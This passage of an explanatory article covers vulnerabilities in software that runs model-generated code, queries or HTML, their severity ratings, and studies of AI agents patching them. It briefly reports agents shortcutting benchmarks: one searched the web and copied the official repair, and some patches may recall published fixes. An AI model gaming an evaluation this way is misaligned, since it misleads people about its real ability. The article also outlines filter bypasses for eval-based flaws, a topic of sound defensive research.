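Ma and colleagues divided the 41 vulnerabilities into five categories. The largest, with 20, covers software that executes generated code or expressions. The others include software that runs database queries written by a model, agents that take harmful actions, and web pages that display a model's reply without making it safe first.

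The total depends heavily on the definition. An earlier version of the study, whose data appeared in March as *LLMCVE* (2026), counted 205 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, five times as many as the later one. In those, the model was most often the target of the attack. The earlier version took its list of software mainly from the bug bounty site Huntr, so it probably underrepresented products outside that program.

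### Why half of them are rated critical

Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 21 (51.2 percent) are rated critical, meaning they have a CVSS score of at least 9.0. In the broader March collection, the share was 23.4 percent.

The gap between this share and that of other software is less clear, because the paper's abstract and body give different figures. According to the abstract, the share is 15.5 percent higher than in the comparison group and 30.3 percent higher than in conventional software. If these are percentage points, the first figure is slightly off, since 27 critical ratings among 75 vulnerabilities would give a gap of 15.2 points and 26 would give 16.6. This discrepancy is too small to matter, but with only 41 vulnerabilities, changing a handful of ratings would move the result much more.

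Ratings can easily change. Vanna's chart flaw, for example, is critical in one of its two records and not in the other.

Assessors must also decide what access an attacker needs. vLLM is a program for running language models on one's own servers. Its parser for tool requests from the model Qwen3 Coder used `eval` to convert some parameters into Python values. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "important" rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials.

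The lower rating makes sense for an attacker who contacts vLLM directly, but it may understate the danger for some applications. A public chatbot, for example, may log in to vLLM with its own credentials and pass along questions from strangers. A stranger whose question can shape the tool request doesn't need a login.

### Five agents, four models and 25.8 percent

Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI could repair the flaws. A repair agent is a model with tools for reading and changing a project's source code, and often for running its tests. They tried all 20 combinations of five such agents and four models. A patch counted as correct only if it stopped every variant of the attack and kept the software's normal functions working.

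The agents' average success rate at repair was 25.8 percent. Of the 20 vulnerabilities that execute generated code, the weakest combination repaired two (10 percent) and the strongest repaired 15 (75 percent). The agents did much worse in three of the other categories, where many combinations repaired nothing. The four categories besides code execution contain only 21 vulnerabilities in total, so a rate of zero may rest on very few cases.

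The choice of model explains part of the spread. The March version of the study used the agents SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover, Agentless, Aider and OpenHands, each with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex. Adding up the five agents' results gives:

| Vulnerabilities | Repaired with GPT-4o | Repaired with GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All those tested | 71 of 445 attempts (16%) | 193 of 445 attempts (43%) |
| Those involving prompts | 6 of 128 attempts (5%) | 32 of 128 attempts (25%) |

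The newer model was five times as successful on the prompt-related flaws, though they remained harder than the rest.

Correct patches in the May trial changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the comparison group. The flaws in Ma and colleagues' study seem to need larger repairs than other flaws in AI software, but 43 lines is not unusual for a security repair in Python. In *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 100 Python vulnerabilities of all kinds, the developers' own repairs changed a median of 65 lines.

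### Patches that met one goal and missed the other

A patch had to stop the attack and keep the software working, and the most common failure was to do only one of these. Some patches left a variant of the attack open, and others broke something users needed.

In the March trial, 119 of the 626 failed attempts never produced a patch that could be tested, usually because the agent ran out of time, could not find the flaw or wrote a patch in the wrong format. The other 507 failed when the researchers checked them. Incomplete repairs and broken functions together typically made up more than 70 percent of those 507. Five researchers inspected every patch, more than 1,000 in all, because a test with one known attack would have accepted some of the incomplete repairs.

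Ma and colleagues' explanation is that agents filter the surface of the text, for instance by rejecting suspicious words, when the boundary that needs protection is at the sink. Suppose a program expects a list of numbers from the model and reads it with `eval`. A harmless expression shows the difference between the two approaches:

```python
import ast

text = "(6).__class__"

if "import" not in text:
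    eval(text)              # passes the filter and returns int

ast.literal_eval(text)      # ValueError
```

The filter rejects text containing one word, but any other text still runs as code. The last line replaces the sink with a function that can only read values, so the text cannot run as code however it is worded.

### Does this explain failed repairs of `eval` and `exec`?

Ma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with two cases, one about SQL and one about HTML. Neither involves Python code, although code execution is their largest category.

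The March version describes an agent's attempt to repair Vanna's chart step. Just before the call to `exec`, the agent added a check that parsed the generated program and rejected more than 20 kinds of syntax, including imports, lambdas and `for` loops. The patch also removed Python's built-in functions. The researchers judged that it stopped the attack but also stopped normal charts from working, so the patch failed.

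This agent found the right line and examined the program's structure instead of filtering surface text, much as human developers did in several frameworks. Its mistake was to keep `exec` and try to make the Python it runs safe, which meant blocking either too much or too little.

The researchers rejected the patch because they saw flexible, model-written charts as central to Vanna. A developer might disagree, since Vanna can also draw charts from fixed rules. If an agent had been told that those charts were enough, it could have removed the call to `exec` with a few lines of code. So whether such a repair is correct depends partly on which functions the graders decide to preserve.

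People wrote Langroid's repair, and it failed. The filter in its table agent was in the right place, directly before the pandas `eval` call, but it still failed, as PALChain's successive filters had. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-383* (2026) rates the bypass 9.4 under CVSS version 4.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is partly right for code execution. A check on the user's question is too far from the sink to be reliable, but moving the check to the sink helps little if the text still reaches `eval` or `exec` with the application's permissions. The repair has to replace the evaluator with something less powerful or isolate the code.

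This may also explain why the best combination repaired 15 of the 20 flaws. Some of these flaws probably resemble the one in vLLM, where the software only needed to read a value, which a safer function can do. An agent can find a call to `eval` by searching for the word. Flaws in software that has to run whole programs are harder to repair, because a complete fix may need a container or another service that the agent cannot set up by editing source code.

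The figure of 15 could also be too high, because the researchers tested each patch against the attack variants they had. A filter that stops all of those can still fail against a new one.

### New attacks on finished patches

In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. In their system, one agent writes an attack and another patches the program until the attack fails. The first agent then attacks the patched program, and the patch must also block any new attack that works.

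Researchers tested a two-agent system, in which one agent attacks and the other writes patches, on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. In 41 percent of runs, the attacking agent found a different way to exploit the same vulnerability after a patch had blocked the first. The researchers also tested patches against a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen. Of the attacks in this set that the official repair blocks, patches from an ordinary single attempt with Claude Code blocked 78.1 percent, and patches from the two-agent system blocked 84.7 percent.

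Official repairs were also incomplete. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, tried to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder. They compared the start of each file's path with the folder's path as plain text, so a file in `target_EVIL` passed a check meant for `target`. They corrected the check more than nine years later.

An agent that repairs a call to `exec` could use the same procedure. LangChain's developers patched PALChain in a similar way, except that outside researchers supplied each new attack after the previous patch was released.

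### What newer models can repair

Models have improved since the LiLCVE trial, and several later studies measure repair with stricter tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) tested three Claude models on 112 bugs in C/C++, Go and Rust. It checked whether the known attack still worked and also ran the tests that the software's developers had written for their own repair. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 213 C and C++ vulnerabilities and checked each patch against additional attacks, normal inputs and the project's own tests.

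| Model | Study | Stopped the known attack | Passed the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Le and colleagues | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Le and colleagues | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Le and colleagues | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5 | Shen and colleagues | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shen and colleagues | 98.1% | 58.2% |

The GPT results are for the agent OpenHands. With OpenAI's own agent, Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the stricter tests, at 59.2 percent. Newer models write better patches, but about 33 percent of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stop the known attack still fail the stricter tests, as do about 41 percent of those from GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenHands. Giving the agents up to five times the budget barely helped. Neither study includes the still newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

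Shen and colleagues also found that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol tended to add a check where a crash appeared and leave the faulty code alone, a habit similar to the one Ma and colleagues describe. When a C program crashes, the error report lists the functions that were running. In an existing set of 300 repair tasks, 81 percent of the agent's patches changed one of those functions. When the developers had fixed the cause elsewhere, 64 percent of the patches still did so. An agent with the same habit would respond to a prompt injection by filtering the attacker's wording, because that is the visible evidence.

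These success rates do not apply directly to flaws like the one in the café application. Most of the bugs are in languages where a memory error causes a crash, which gives the agent a precise starting point, whereas injected Python can run without any error.

The 100 vulnerabilities that Bui and colleagues collected are closer to those in LLM frameworks. They are all in Python, and they include four in RestrictedPython and seven in picklescan, a tool that looks for harmful code in pickle files. Each comes with a test for the attack and tests for normal functions. OpenHands repaired 41 of them using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The same model repaired only four when it wrote patches from a prompt without running the code. Across all the methods tested, 119 patches stopped the attack, but 15 of those broke something else.

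Agents may have achieved some of the reported successes by recalling or looking up existing repairs. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches in the set of 300 tasks closely matched the developers' published repairs. Le and colleagues watched one agent search the web for the official repair of its assigned bug, then copy the approach. LiLCVE also consists of public records, so an agent may have seen some of the answers. An agent could not have copied an official repair for Vanna's chart flaw, because the maintainers never released one.
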